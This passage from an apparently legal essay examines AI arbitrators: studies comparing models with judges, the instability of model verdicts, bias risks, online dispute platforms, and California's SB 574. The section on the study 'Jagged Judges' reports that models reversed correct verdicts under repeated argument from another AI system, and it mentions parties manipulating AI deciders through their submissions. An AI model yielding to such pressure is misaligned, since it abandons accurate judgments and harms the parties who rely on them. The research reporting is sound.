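Respondents won 66 of the 100 cases, including 10 of the 12 about insurance. Luck is an unlikely explanation, since 100 tosses of a fair coin produce at least 66 heads only about once in a thousand runs. Gandall and colleagues concede that the result could indicate "structural bias", but think it more likely that the law favored the respondents. They add that most insurance refusals are upheld on appeal, although they report in a footnote that 83% of appeals succeed for one type of health insurance decision. Since nobody recorded who should have won each scenario, the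 test can't show which explanation is right.

### The same case before judges and models

Two later experiments did compare models with professionals. In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2026) gave GPT-4o a war crimes appeal that 31 federal judges had decided in an earlier study. (Eric Posner is a Chicago law professor, not the judge who wrote about the three monkeys.) The four versions of the case varied how sympathetic the defendant was and whether precedent supported or opposed conviction. GPT-4o decided each version 25 times. When the precedent supported the conviction and the defendant was sympathetic, it upheld the conviction every time, while only about 40% of the judges did. Like the 91 law students who had also taken the test, it mostly followed precedent and ignored sympathy.

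The trial judgments averaged 164,000 words, too long for GPT-4o, so the model worked from summaries it had written itself. That would be a serious handicap in a large arbitration, where a summary might omit a decisive clause.

In *Silicon Formalism*, Posner and Saran (2026) then gave GPT-5 a more ordinary case, all at once. A passenger had suffered $750,000 in pain, disfigurement and similar harm in a car accident. Kansas capped damages for such harm at $250,000, and Nebraska had no cap. A court in Wyoming had to apply the law of the state where the accident happened. A court in South Dakota had to apply the law of the state with the "most significant relationship" to the dispute, normally the one where both people lived. The researchers varied the court, the place of the accident and which party seemed more deserving. In the original study, 61 federal judges each had 50 minutes to decide.

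| Decision-maker | Share of decisions that followed the law |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | 100% |
| Gemini 3 Pro (Google) | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) | 92% |
| GPT-4o (OpenAI) | 90% |
| o4-mini (OpenAI) | 79% |
| Llama 4 Maverick (Meta) | 75% |
| 61 federal judges | 52% |
| Llama 4 Scout (Meta) | 50% |
| GPT-4.1 (OpenAI) | 50% |

GPT-5 was right in all 200 runs, and Posner and Saran found its written reasons clear and accurate every time. None of the eight models favoured the more sympathetic party. The best models in the table date from 2025, and their makers have since released stronger ones.

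These results make outdated the older view that language models can't apply a legal rule reliably. Posner and Saran cite 2024 research in which models gave false information in response to 58–88% of legal queries. Comparing those models with GPT-5 is not quite fair, because GPT-5 was given all the relevant authorities. But an arbitrator in a documents-only case often has them too, since the parties supply them.

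The judges' 52% probably understates their ability, since they had no clerks and little time. Posner and Saran also doubt that the South Dakota test has only one right answer, so some of the judges' "errors" may have been legitimate uses of discretion. The judges seem to have disliked the cap, since 31% of them applied it, whereas the law called for 46%. Perhaps they thought it unjust to a badly injured woman.

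Whether parties should prefer the machine's strictness depends on who they are. Posner and Saran warn that judges who bend rules to avoid injustice may help the law develop and maintain public acceptance of it, and that a machine that always follows the rules could endanger both. This concern matters less in arbitration, where awards rarely become precedents. Two companies that negotiated a $2,000 cap on deductions presumably want an arbitrator who applies it, while a shopper who never read her contract has more reason to want one who hesitates to apply its terms strictly.

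Neither experiment tested how well a model finds facts, because the researchers supplied facts that a court had found or the parties had agreed on. Marlow and Dunning disagree about whether the switchboards were faulty, and a model that always picks the right rule could still rely on the wrong inspection report.

### Asking the same question twice

Virginia's highest court once removed a judge who had settled a child custody question by tossing a coin. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2025), in *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions*, found that chance can also affect language models' answers, which may differ when the same legal question is repeated. They took 500 federal appeals on which the judges had split two to one, changed the names and condensed each case to five paragraphs. They then asked three models about each case 20 times in identical words, with randomness set to zero.

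Claude 3.5 named different winners in different runs on 10.6% of the questions, GPT-4o on 43.0% and Gemini 1.5 on 50.4%. A legal expert who reviewed pairs of contradictory answers found no unsound analysis. The models had weighed the same arguments differently between runs. Marlow could therefore lose $34,000 in one run and win in another, even if the reasoning was sound in both.

Those models date from 2024, and newer ones appear more consistent. In *Same Scores, Different Decisions* (2026), Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash each answered 30 questions about ten contracts three times, and about 4% of the pairs of answers differed. But classifying a clause is easier than deciding a close appeal, so newer models may explain only part of the improvement. GPT-5 gave the same answer 25 times out of 25 in each version of the car accident case, even when Posner and Saran changed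 the instructions, but that case was also easier than the split appeals. The figures from 2024 therefore no longer describe good models on questions with a clear answer, and somebody should rerun the 500 hard questions with newer models.

Rewording a question seems to change models' verdicts less than it used to, though the evidence is thin. *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments* (2026) tested five current model families on ten moral questions, each worded two ways. Every model gave the same verdict on both wordings for at least nine of the ten questions.

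Pressure has a much larger effect. *Jagged Judges* (2026), a study by Meta, tested nine leading models on tasks such as deciding whether a text was toxic, using examples on which models were likely to be unsure. Trivial changes to the request altered 2–9% of verdicts. When a second AI system argued against a verdict for ten rounds, the models reversed it 62–91% of the time, depending on the task. Where the researchers knew the right answer, the reversals were mostly for the worse.

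Nobody has shown that this happens with legal disputes. But a losing party has an incentive to keep arguing, and some parties may try to manipulate the system through what they submit. A provider can limit the risk by allowing each side the same fixed number of submissions and closing the file before the system decides.

Inconsistency can also help identify close cases. A provider could run each case twenty times and send it to a human if the runs split eleven to nine. *Jagged Judges* found that, among predictors that take little compute, the degree of agreement among several models best predicted which verdicts would later change. A human arbitrator who finds a case close may say so in the award, but often doesn't.

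### Whom a machine might favour

Companies that arbitrate often are valuable customers, for AI providers as for human arbitrators. An AI system won't rule for Dunning in the hope of another appointment, but its provider can adjust it to please Dunning's industry. Gandall and colleagues suggest that clients could choose the standards by which Fortuna grades and trains its models. Insurers, they say, might prefer awards that cite the policy to awards that cite a common-law rule. They present this as a preference about citations, but it could change who wins, because an exclusion in the policy may favour the insurer, while common-law courts often read an unclear exclusion in the customer's favour.

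Training on past awards can introduce a bias that nobody intended. Georgetown Law's *AI Arbitration* raises this concern about the American Arbitration Association's AI Arbitrator, which was trained on past construction awards. If the arbitrators in those cases were too ready to believe general contractors, the system may have the same bias. The association doesn't appear to have published how often each kind of party won those cases.

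Better tools can also give one side an advantage. Alvarez & Marsal (2026), a consulting firm, expects parties to build "shadow" models that imitate the AI Arbitrator and test their arguments on them before filing. The association's Resolution Simulator already lets a party do something similar for a fee. Dunning could test five versions of its defence and file the most successful one, and Marlow would need to spend as much to keep up.

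Bias is hard to detect from an award's written reasons. In the war crimes experiment, the judges were harder on the unsympathetic defendant, yet none mentioned sympathy in their reasons. A biased machine could write equally proper reasons, so researchers have to look for patterns by changing one detail and running the case again. *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments* did this with the demographic details of the people in its scenarios. Some verdicts changed, though GPT-5.5's varied half as much when it reasoned before answering.

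The American Arbitration Association's *How Trust and Transparency Are Shaping Arbitration's Future* defends the AI Arbitrator by citing Bridget McCormack's observation that people accept opaque human decisions despite decades of research on their flaws. It also describes AI tools as inviting scrutiny. This argument is good for a system that outsiders may test, but much weaker for one whose draft awards even the parties can't see.

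### Why past awards are a poor answer key

Testing an AI arbitrator on old disputes can show how often it agrees with the humans who decided them, but those humans may have been wrong. A high score would therefore show only that it can imitate arbitrators. If 61 judges can divide almost evenly over whether to follow the law, a single past decision is an unreliable standard of correctness.

The score can also mislead in simpler ways. If claimants won 70% of the old cases, a program that always picks the claimant scores 70% without reading anything. If the old awards unfairly favoured general contractors, a system has to copy that unfairness to score 100%. Posner and Saran add that published decisions may have been in a model's training data, and that most disputes settle, so the cases that reach a decision aren't typical. Awards are harder to find than judgments, so they are less likely to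 be in the training data, but this also keeps outsiders from checking the results.

Low agreement with the courts is just as hard to interpret. On Blair-Stanek and Van Durme's 500 split appeals, the three models agreed with the courts 46–54% of the time and with each other 70–79% of the time. The models might tend to make the same mistakes, or the five-paragraph summaries they were given might have made one side look stronger than it did in the full record, which the courts had seen.

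*Can LLMs Help Decentralized Dispute Arbitration* (2026) reports much higher agreement. It compared models' decisions with the final rulings in disputes on the betting site Polymarket, where holders of a digital token vote on contested outcomes. But the study scores models against the vote, so a model that correctly disagreed with a mistaken vote would be marked wrong.

Using another AI system to mark the work doesn't solve the problem. In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025), language models took the exam for members of Poland's National Board of Appeal. GPT-4o, acting as examiner, gave their written work far higher marks than human examiners did and missed many of the legal weaknesses the human examiners had found. Newer models may mark better, but a provider would have to show this before relying on them.

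### A better trial

A better trial would use new disputes that no model could have seen. Experienced construction lawyers could write 200 case files as messy as real ones, with contradictory reports, irrelevant emails and several hundred pages of contract. Half the files would include a planted detail that settles a point beyond argument, such as a cap on deductions in an appendix. The lawyers would know the correct answer on that point, so those files would measure correctness directly.

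The other half would be close cases. Five arbitrators would decide each one separately, without seeing the machine's answer. If any two of them agree on the winner 80% of the time, a system that agrees with them about as often is performing like another member of the group, and it should not be held to 95%. The test should compare the sums awarded as well as the winners, because an award of only $4,000 to Marlow still counts as a ruling for Marlow.

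To test consistency, the researchers would run every file many times, reword it and reverse the order of the briefs. To test impartiality, they would swap the companies' names and sizes and make the provider's best customer the claimant in one version and the respondent in another. They would also check whether the system's mistakes cost subcontractors more than general contractors. Uneven error of this kind is the third measure in *LLMs on Trial*.

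Independent graders would then read the human and machine awards in the same format, without knowing which were which. The provider would publish all the results, identify the exact version of the system tested, and repeat the trial whenever it changed the model. No provider of AI arbitration appears to have done anything like this. The trial would be expensive, mainly because of the arbitrators' fees, but discovering a bias after 10,000 final awards would cost far more.

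### What people say they would accept

Most surveys on AI in arbitration ask people who work in the field. According to White & Case, the 2025 Queen Mary survey included in-house lawyers, arbitrators, outside counsel, academics, experts and funders. The 28% who said the risk of due-process challenges was holding back AI gave a practical reason for caution. They might still think the technology is fair, or distrust it for other reasons.

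*Trust in Legal AI Grows with Experience* (2026), a study by the American Arbitration Association with the legal research company Jus Mundi, found that arbitration professionals who regularly used AI trusted it significantly more than those who didn't, though concerns remained. The title implies that using AI builds trust, but people who already trust AI are also more likely to use it. The association also sells an AI service, so it has an interest in the first explanation.

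Saluja and Chatterjee (2026), in *AI in arbitration and its effect on juniors in law firms*, report that practitioners at a Singapore arbitration event were content for AI to help tribunals with administrative and other tasks, but not to make the final decision.

Members of the public are also wary. In *Trade-Offs in Deploying Legal AI* (2026), respondents rated how trustworthy, fair and unbiased AI recommendations generally are, and the average was 2.92 on a scale from one to five. In *Having Your Day in Robot Court*, Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia ran two experiments, with scenarios that included a consumer arbitration. They found a "human-AI fairness gap", meaning that people considered a human judge's procedure fairer than a machine's. But *Judges versus artificial intelligence in juror decision-making in criminal trials* cites a conflicting experiment, in which 958 Dutch participants rated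 automated decisions as more useful than those of human experts in important judicial matters.

People largely stop seeing AI decisions as less fair when a human takes part. In *AI, Human, and Hybrid Judges* (2026), 264 participants rated decisions by AI judges as less fair than those by human judges, but rated joint decisions by a human and an AI much like those of a human alone. Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap*, tested the same idea on 7,651 people, again with arbitration among the scenarios. The gap disappeared overall when a human reviewed the algorithm's recommendation and made the final decision, though for some groups it only narrowed.

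Even minimal human review closed the gap. A provider could therefore win public acceptance with a reviewer who spends two minutes on each award, although this would do little to make the awards more accurate. These experiments measure how fair a procedure seems, which in this case is a poor guide to how well it protects the parties.

Participants in these experiments also had no money at stake. The American Arbitration Association has better evidence, because whenever a claimant chooses its AI Arbitrator, the respondent must decide whether to accept. The association doesn't appear to have published how many respondents accept.

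## Online platforms that decide disputes and carry out the result

Marlow's difficulty has been that Dunning holds the money. Suppose Dunning had instead paid the last $40,000 to an online platform, and both companies had agreed that the platform's AI system would decide who got it. If the system awards Marlow $34,000, the platform sends Marlow that sum and returns $6,000 to Dunning. Marlow doesn't need a court to enforce the decision, so no judge has to decide whether it is legally an award unless Dunning sues.

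A decision like this is self-executing, because whoever already controls the money, account or asset carries it out. This shifts the burden of litigation from the winner, who would otherwise have to go to court to enforce an unpaid award, to the loser, who has to find a legal claim and pay for a lawsuit.

Lawyers use the term online dispute resolution (ODR) for settling or deciding disputes through any online platform. Some of these platforms hold the assets in dispute, while others issue decisions that are worth little until a court enforces them.

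### Marketplaces and payment companies

When a buyer on eBay reports that a camera arrived broken, the seller has three business days to resolve the problem. Either can then ask eBay to step in, and eBay usually decides within two days. If the buyer wins, eBay refunds her and recovers the money from the seller, often from sales proceeds it hasn't yet paid out. PayPal similarly puts the disputed sum on hold, gives the two sides 20 days to settle or ask for a ruling, and then decides.

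Colin Rule, who ran dispute resolution for both companies when eBay owned PayPal, put the caseload at about 60 million disputes a year around 2010, with software handling 90% of them. That 90% includes cases the parties settled by agreement, because much of the work was structured negotiation. A program asked each side what had gone wrong, suggested common solutions such as a partial refund, and closed the case if they agreed. No comparable recent figure seems to be public.

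American state courts alone received more than 80 million cases a year before the pandemic, about half of them traffic matters. China Trade News (2020) repeats the popular claim that eBay resolves more disputes each year than the whole American court system, but this can be true only if the most minor court cases are left out.

Alibaba's Chinese marketplaces have more control over the money, because the payment service Alipay holds the buyer's payment until she confirms the goods have arrived. They also let users decide disputes. On Xianyu, Alibaba's site for second-hand goods, 17 users can vote on a dispute, and the first side to get nine votes wins.

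In a law journal article on how Chinese platforms manage disputes, *我国预防性平台纠纷治理的实践逻辑与优化路径*, Li (2025) describes how customer-service employees and volunteer jurors typically handle cases through a "quasi-judicial" procedure. Li warns that the company's commercial interests can capture the process and that the incentives for jurors are hard to sustain. Many disputes now end up in court anyway. Chinese online retail sales reached 15.52 trillion yuan in 2024, so even a small share of unhappy customers makes a large caseload.

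The loser can usually appeal first to the same company, and eBay requires the appeal within 30 days. A buyer who paid by credit card can also ask the card issuer to reverse the charge, and the issuer may disagree with the marketplace. The buyer and seller can normally still sue each other, though few would do so over something like a camera.

### Domain names

People who register a .com domain name accept the Uniform Domain-Name Dispute-Resolution Policy (UDRP) as part of their contract with the registrar, the company that records who holds each name. ICANN, the non-profit that coordinates the internet's naming system, adopted the policy in 1999 to deal with people who register companies' trademarks as domain names and try to sell the names to those companies.

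A trademark owner files a complaint with one of the providers on ICANN's list and has to prove three things:

- The name is identical or confusingly similar to the trademark.
- The holder has no rights or legitimate interests in it.
- The holder registered the name in bad faith and is using it in bad faith.

The holder has 20 days to respond. One or three human panellists then decide the case from the documents, so the automation is mostly in the filing and the final transfer. The panellists can cancel the name or transfer it to the complainant, but can't award damages.

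The registrar waits ten business days before carrying out the decision. If the holder sues within that time, in a court whose jurisdiction the complainant accepted when filing the complaint, the registrar leaves the domain name where it is. The holder can therefore go to court before losing the name, a right that eBay sellers don't have. This makes the pause more valuable than most internal appeals.

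The World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO), the best-known provider, received more than 6,000 domain-name complaints in 2023 and again in 2024. Domain-name holders lose well over 90% of the cases that its panels decide. Many of these holders are obvious squatters who never reply, but the complainant also chooses the provider. Michael Geist, a Canadian law professor, found in 2001 that complainants had won about 82% of cases at WIPO and at the National Arbitration Forum, the firm that later had to give up debt-collection cases. They had won 63% at eResolution, a smaller provider that closed soon after his study for lack of business.

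American courts don't treat these decisions as awards. In *Dluhos v. Strasberg* (2003), the Third Circuit held that a UDRP proceeding isn't arbitration under the FAA, largely because either side can take the dispute to court whatever the panel decides. A judge therefore considers the case afresh and isn't limited to section 10's narrow grounds for vacating an award. The same year, the Fourth Circuit ruled for a company that a WIPO panel had ordered to transfer barcelona.com to the city council.

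The UDRP works on a large scale without having to be called arbitration, because registrars' contracts with ICANN require them to carry out the panels' decisions.

### Blockchain escrow and voting jurors

Kleros uses code instead of a company to hold and release payments. Two traders can lock a payment into a smart contract, a program on a blockchain that releases the money when a specified event occurs. If the traders have a dispute, that event is a vote by Kleros's jurors.

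In the system Lehmann describes, an algorithm draws jurors from people who have staked digital tokens. The jurors receive the claim, the defence and the evidence electronically, and vote without meeting or knowing one another. Those who vote with the majority earn a fee and a share of the stakes that the minority loses. The losing party can appeal any number of times, each time to a panel twice the size, but each round costs more.

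Kleros's design borrows from the economist Thomas Schelling, who asked people where and when they would meet a stranger in New York if they couldn't communicate. Many chose noon at the information booth in Grand Central Station. Kleros relies on the truth being just as obvious a choice for jurors who can't talk to each other.

Lehmann objects that the scheme pays jurors to guess what others will say. Suppose, for example, that jurors earn a $10 fee if they vote with the majority and lose a $20 stake if they don't. One juror on a panel of three thinks the seller should win, but sees a 70% chance that each of the other two will vote for the buyer. She has a 91% chance of being in the majority if she votes for the buyer, but only a 51% chance if she votes for the seller. On average, she would earn $7.30 by voting for the buyer and lose $4.70 by voting honestly.

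Lehmann concludes that Kleros is a betting system, not arbitration. The objection is strong for disputes where the right answer is surprising, such as those that depend on an unusual contract term. It is much weaker when the question is whether a parcel arrived and the file contains a signed receipt, because each juror can expect the others to reach the same answer.

AI may change which answer jurors converge on. A juror who wants to match the others could ask a popular chatbot, assuming they'll do the same, and jurors would then vote for the chatbot's answer whether or not it was right. Some newer projects use AI models openly. GenLayer, for example, has designed a blockchain on which computers running language models vote on questions such as whether a finished website matches its specification. Such systems appear to have no public record of a substantial caseload.

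Kleros seems to have decided a few thousand disputes at most since 2018, fewer than eBay's old system received in an hour. One reason may be that smart contracts can reach few assets. *The Future of Justice*, an article on enforcing online awards, points out that code can transfer only assets already under its control, whereas most commercial wealth consists of things like land, bank deposits and unpaid invoices. Lehmann adds that defendants may not want to lock up assets in advance, and that any sum they lock up may be too small.

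An online vote on Kleros decided a Mexican dispute over unpaid rent on a property. No smart contract was holding the rent, so the landlord needed a human arbitrator to copy the result into an award, issued in 2021, and a court to enforce it.

If a smart contract holds the money, a loser who has run out of appeals is in a worse position than one on eBay. There may be no company to sue, and if the winner is known only by a pseudonym, a court order to return the money may be of little use because nobody can tell whom to serve.

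### Online loans in China

An online lender, unlike a marketplace, has already handed over the money. It needs a court's help to collect from the borrower's salary or savings account, and an arbitration award is a quick way to get that help.

Shanghai's peer-to-peer lending industry, which had 252 platforms in operation, began drafting guidelines in March 2018 to introduce online arbitration, according to Kankan News (2018). Supporters presented it as a replacement for violent debt collectors. A lender could upload its evidence, get an electronic award in as little as seven working days and ask a court to enforce it. An official of the Guangzhou Arbitration Commission said the parties could choose their arbitrator and the type of hearing online.

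Some commissions went further and issued awards when the loan was made, before the borrower had missed a payment. The lender could then enforce the award if the borrower defaulted. In June 2018 the Supreme People's Court, China's highest court, instructed lower courts not to accept applications to enforce such awards and to dismiss any they had already accepted. Chinese law provides for the arbitration of disputes, and no dispute existed when the loan was made. The court also treated it as a serious breach of procedure if a commission had denied the borrower a chance to object to the arbitrator, present evidence or answer the claim.

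Other abuses are harder to spot. The Supreme People's Court's *Ten Model Cases of Judicial Review of Arbitration* (2024) includes a peer-to-peer loan from April 2018, secured by a mortgage on the guarantor's property. Both contracts sent disputes to the local court. After three transfers, the debt belonged to a trading company, which produced copies with an arbitration clause stamped into a blank space in one contract and added by hand to the other. The company won an award in 2019. A court in Nanning annulled the award because nothing showed that the borrower or guarantor had agreed to the change. The Supreme People's Court used the case to remind arbitration commissions to check for consent before accepting online-loan claims.

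In another of the ten cases, a man named Zhang said he first heard of an arbitration when a court notified him that it was enforcing the award. A media company had brought a claim against him under a contract for live-streamers. Neither the identity number on the payee's bank account nor the telephone number the company had given the tribunal was his. Zhang had a chance to contest the award only because the company needed a court to collect it. The court sent the case back to be arbitrated again, and the company dropped its claim.

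Chinese courts are less willing to intervene if the complaint is about the decision itself. Supreme People's Court Monitor's *Judicial interpretations & arbitration* (2018) describes borrowers who challenged an award because the tribunal had ignored the legal cap on interest. The court replied that the award resulted from the tribunal's independent judgment.

A clear signature is also strong evidence that a party agreed to arbitrate. In a case that the law firm BCLP reports in *HK Court Refuses Borrower's Challenge to Enforcement of Arbitral Award*, a Hong Kong court enforced an award arising from a two-page loan agreement with the arbitration clause on the first page and the signatures on the second. The clause let the lender choose arbitration under a set of online rules.

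China has since made online arbitration part of its ordinary law. The legislature adopted the revised Arbitration Law on 12 September 2025, according to CMS's *Overview of Arbitration in China*, and it took effect on 1 March 2026. Mondaq's *Efficient Arbitration Pathways Under the Revised PRC Arbitration Law* says the law makes online proceedings the default, so a case can go ahead online unless a party expressly objects. This means a case can proceed online against a borrower who doesn't object because they never saw the notice.

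### Indian lenders and the platforms they chose

Indian lenders also arbitrate small debts in bulk on private platforms. The arbitrators are human, but software handles the filing and notices and may pick the arbitrator. Lenders and borrowers have disagreed over who chose the platform.

L&T Finance lent money to a business called Jai Paras Material Store in 2022. In March 2025, after the borrower defaulted, the lender proposed arbitration on a platform called Presolv360. The borrower didn't answer, so the lender went ahead alone. The platform appointed an arbitrator and sent notices by email, WhatsApp and text message. In July the arbitrator ruled for the lender without having heard from the borrower.

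The Calcutta High Court refused to enforce the award on 14 May 2026. According to KNA LLP's *Unilateral ODR Appointment of Sole Arbitrator Invalid*, the lender argued that an independent institution had appointed the arbitrator. Justice Gaurang Kanth answered that "form cannot save what substance condemns". A party with a stake in the outcome can't appoint the sole arbitrator, so it also can't choose the body that does unless the other side agrees. The lender should have asked a court to appoint an arbitrator.

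The borrower had also missed the deadline for challenging the award, but the judge held that this didn't make the award valid, because an award by an arbitrator with no authority is void from the start and silence isn't consent. The judgment in *D S Textiles vs IIFL Finance Limited* (2026) quotes an earlier ruling that the appointment, the one-sided proceedings and the award were all "liable to be ignored".

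Having an algorithm appoint the tribunal doesn't cure a one-sided appointment. LiveLaw's *Institutional Appointments After Radiance And Era* explains that in *Radiance Galore v. Yes Bank*, the bank chose the platform after the dispute arose, and the Bombay High Court held the appointment void even though the platform's software had selected the tribunal. The court also ordered the platforms Presolv360 and AdresNow to explain how they comply with the ban on one-sided appointments, according to Bar and Bench's *After glitch, Bombay High Court quizzes ODR platforms*. A lender that chose an AI arbitrator's provider after a default would presumably face the same objection, even if the software was neutral.

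Lenders can secure a borrower's consent to arbitration on an online platform by naming the platform in the loan terms. On 10 December 2025 Somasekhar Sundaresan, the judge in *Radiance Galore*, rejected a borrower's challenge in *Amit Chaurasia v. ICICI Bank*. The bank's loan letter linked to its terms and conditions, according to IndiaLaw's *Pre-Agreed Online Dispute Resolution Clause Prevails*. Those terms provided for arbitration on a platform that the judge, as quoted by SCC Online, called "named and pre-agreed", and he found this enough for consent. He then sent both sides to mediation.

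The distinction makes sense in law because a borrower can refuse terms before signing but cannot refuse a choice the lender makes afterwards. In practice, the lender chooses the platform in both cases, and a borrower who needs the loan has no more real choice than a job applicant who needs work.

Repeat business can also raise doubts about an arbitrator's independence. India's arbitration statute lists relationships that raise such doubts, including repeated recent appointments by the same party. In *The Fifth Schedule of the Arbitration Act*, Dalal asks how far that list applies if a platform handles a financial institution's disputes in bulk. If the platform is treated as making the appointments, an arbitrator could decide hundreds of one bank's cases without the bank having appointed them to any.

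The rulings haven't ended the practice. Borrowers in a Delhi High Court case (2026) challenged an award, saying the loan agreement gave the lender exclusive power to appoint the arbitrator. LexBlog's *Waste of an ODR process* describes a lender that withdrew its arbitration once the borrower challenged the award, and reports that the Bombay High Court had noticed other financial institutions doing the same.

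A lender may lose little by withdrawing when borrowers challenge its awards. Suppose it obtains 10,000 invalid awards and 200 borrowers go to court. It can give up those 200 and use the other 9,800 to frighten people into paying. The Calcutta ruling limits this only when the lender asks a court to enforce an award, because the judge can then reject an invalid award even if the borrower never objected.

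### A public tribunal and a platform that few traders used

British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal also works mainly online, but the province created it by statute and appoints its members. It decides most small claims of up to C$5,000 and other matters such as disputes in apartment buildings, and it receives several thousand claims a year. A free questionnaire gives people legal information and template letters before they file. The parties then try to negotiate, with a staff member's help if needed. If they can't agree, a human tribunal member decides, usually on written submissions, and the tribunal publishes the reasons.

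The tribunal's authority comes from the legislature, so a respondent can't avoid it by refusing consent. Unlike the Indian lenders, the claimant has no say in who decides. The winner files the order with a court to enforce it, and the loser has 60 days to ask the province's Supreme Court for judicial review.

The European Union's ODR platform, which opened to consumers in 2016, had no power to decide disputes. It forwarded a shopper's complaint to the trader and, if both agreed on a dispute body, passed the case to that body. Most traders didn't respond. The EU closed the platform on 20 July 2025 because of low use, after finding that only about 200 cases a year across the Union reached a dispute body.

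Making complaints easy to file evidently isn't enough, because a trader can ignore an EU complaint form. eBay can make a trader comply because it is holding the trader's money, and a tribunal can because a court will enforce its order.

### A frozen balance of $5,000

Nadia sells refurbished cameras on an American marketplace that also processes her payments. Three buyers complain within a week, just as her sales double. An AI system treats this as a sign of fraud and freezes the $5,000 in her account for 180 days, and no employee reviews the decision.

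The freeze isn't arbitration, because no buyer has brought a claim for $5,000 and the system hasn't decided anything between two parties. The marketplace is using a term in its own contract to protect itself in case Nadia disappears and it has to refund her customers, much as a landlord holds on to a deposit.

Now suppose the system reviews the buyers' messages and photographs and Nadia's replies, then refunds two of the three buyers a total of $1,100 from her balance. This is much closer to arbitration, because a third party has considered both sides and decided between them. But the marketplace has a stake in the outcome, since it may have to cover the refunds if Nadia can't, and it benefits when buyers come back. Its terms also normally leave the buyer and the seller free to sue each other, which persuaded the court in *Dluhos* that the UDRP isn't arbitration.

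A better name is "internal decision", the term a Shanghai court used for rulings by the Chinese Football Association's arbitration committee, which draw their force from the members' agreement to the association's rules. In that case, one of the model cases selected by the Supreme People's Court, two football clubs had a contract about players on loan, and the court considered whether the committee had to hear their dispute. It allowed the lawsuit to proceed, partly because the club that sued was no longer registered with the association. The refund from Nadia's balance is also an internal decision.

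Nadia has more rights if the refund is only an internal decision than if it is an award under the FAA. If it were an award, she would have three months to challenge it, and an honest mistake about the cameras would stand. She could challenge it for evident partiality by the marketplace, but a judge wouldn't look at the photographs. If it is an internal decision, she can sue for her money, and the judge can consider whether the cameras were faulty and whether the contract allowed the freeze.

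Those rights are harder to use than they sound, because the contract may let the marketplace hold funds whenever it suspects fraud. Nadia would then have to show that the marketplace acted in bad faith or went beyond what the term allows. She has a better argument if the marketplace added the term after she joined. In *Douglas v. U.S. District Court* (2007), a case that *The Future of Justice* discusses, the Ninth Circuit refused to hold a customer to new terms that a telephone company had posted on its website without telling him.

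Her contract probably also requires her to take any claim against the company to arbitration. A human arbitrator might then review what the AI did, and a court could review the arbitrator's decision only on narrow grounds. Many American user agreements still allow claims in small-claims court, where an individual in California can claim up to $12,500 without a lawyer. But the money might be back in her account before the hearing. She needs a reason for the freeze and a person who can lift it within days, while she can still pay her suppliers. EU law partly meets these needs by requiring most online platforms to explain such restrictions and to have qualified staff supervise their handling of complaints.

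Nadia's marketplace can't blame its fraud system, so it makes little difference to her claim that a machine made the decision. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the Civil Resolution Tribunal held the airline liable after its website's chatbot gave a grieving passenger wrong information about discounted fares. The tribunal member called the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions "a remarkable submission".

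If the marketplace's terms said that its AI "arbitrates" all account reviews, a judge deciding whether the freeze was arbitration would probably still look at what the system does and who controls it, as the Calcutta court did. The marketplace has little reason to add such a term, because confirming an award would only give it a judgment for money it already holds.

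## What lawmakers can forbid even when both parties agree

Marlow and Dunning can choose their arbitrator, and a marketplace can write its own dispute rules, but only within limits that legislatures set. Many rules of contract law are defaults, which apply unless the parties agree otherwise. The parties can't contract out of mandatory rules, such as the Dutch rule that arbitrators must be natural persons.

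Under section 3513 of California's Civil Code, people may waive a law "intended solely for" their own benefit, but no private agreement can override "a law established for a public reason". Marlow could waive a right to ten days' notice of defects, because the notice protects only Marlow. The two companies couldn't agree to ignore the electrical code, because it also protects the people who will work in the building. A ban on AI arbitrators could fall into either category, depending on whom it protects.

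### California's SB 574

Governor Gavin Newsom approved Senate Bill 574 (chapter 858, Statutes of 2026) on 30 September 2026. Carolino (2026) reports in *California bill explicitly regulates attorneys’ generative AI use* that the law applies from 1 January 2027.

Most of the act concerns lawyers, but a short part covers arbitrators. In the final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 574* (2026), new section 1282.1 of the Code of Civil Procedure prohibits arbitrators from delegating "any part of their decisionmaking process" to a generative AI tool. Arbitrators also may not rely on AI-generated information from outside the record unless they tell the parties beforehand and, as far as practical, let them comment.

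The first version of the bill in CalMatters' *SB 574* (2026) would have made a trivial change to a reporting rule for the University of California, and the next would have sped up approval of small houses. Senator Thomas Umberg, its author, had turned it into an AI bill by January 2026. It passed the Assembly 75 to 0 and the Senate 39 to 0.

The version that the Senate first passed, in January, went further than the final act. Puri (2026), in *AI in ADR*, quotes its rules for arbitrators in full:

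| Rule in the January draft | In the final act? |
|---|---|
| Arbitrators may not delegate any part of their decision to generative AI | Yes |
| AI may not replace their independent analysis of the facts, law and evidence | No |
| They must avoid delegating any task to AI if this could influence a decision | No |
| They may not rely on AI-generated information from outside the record without telling the parties | Yes |
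| They may not assume that a source exists if the AI can't cite it verifiably | No |
| They are responsible for the whole award | No |

The final act also adds a sentence preserving arbitrators' existing duties of neutrality, competence and diligence.

The Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 574* (2026), an analysis for the January hearing, recorded no known opposition to the bill. By July the American Arbitration Association had registered as "oppose unless amended", according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 574* (2026). In the letter quoted there, the association says that several of its own AI standards match the bill's aims, but warns that such safeguards could "inadvertently impede innovation". It doesn't say which clauses it wanted to change.

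The legislature dropped four of the six rules after that July hearing. The most important of the four to the association was surely the ban on delegating tasks that could influence a decision, since an AI-drafted award is meant to influence one. But the deletion may have changed little. The Assembly committee had described the longer list as using "various synonyms for 'delegate'", so a judge could conclude that legislators were only removing repetition.

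The act restricts judges less than arbitrators, which is odd because parties can choose their arbitrator but not their judge. An earlier version would have required judges to disclose when they or their staff had relied on generative AI for a ruling. The final act only requires the Judicial Council, which makes rules for California's courts, to revisit its existing standard. Under that standard, judges should verify AI output and consider disclosing its use.

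### Can the parties waive the ban?

Section 1282.1 has no exception for parties who agree to let AI decide their dispute, but under section 3513 they could still waive the rule if it exists only for their benefit.

Dunning might argue that this is such a rule. A February comment in the Daily Journal said the bill protects the parties' expectation that a neutral human is deciding their case. Two companies that knowingly chose an AI arbitrator do not expect a human to decide theirs.

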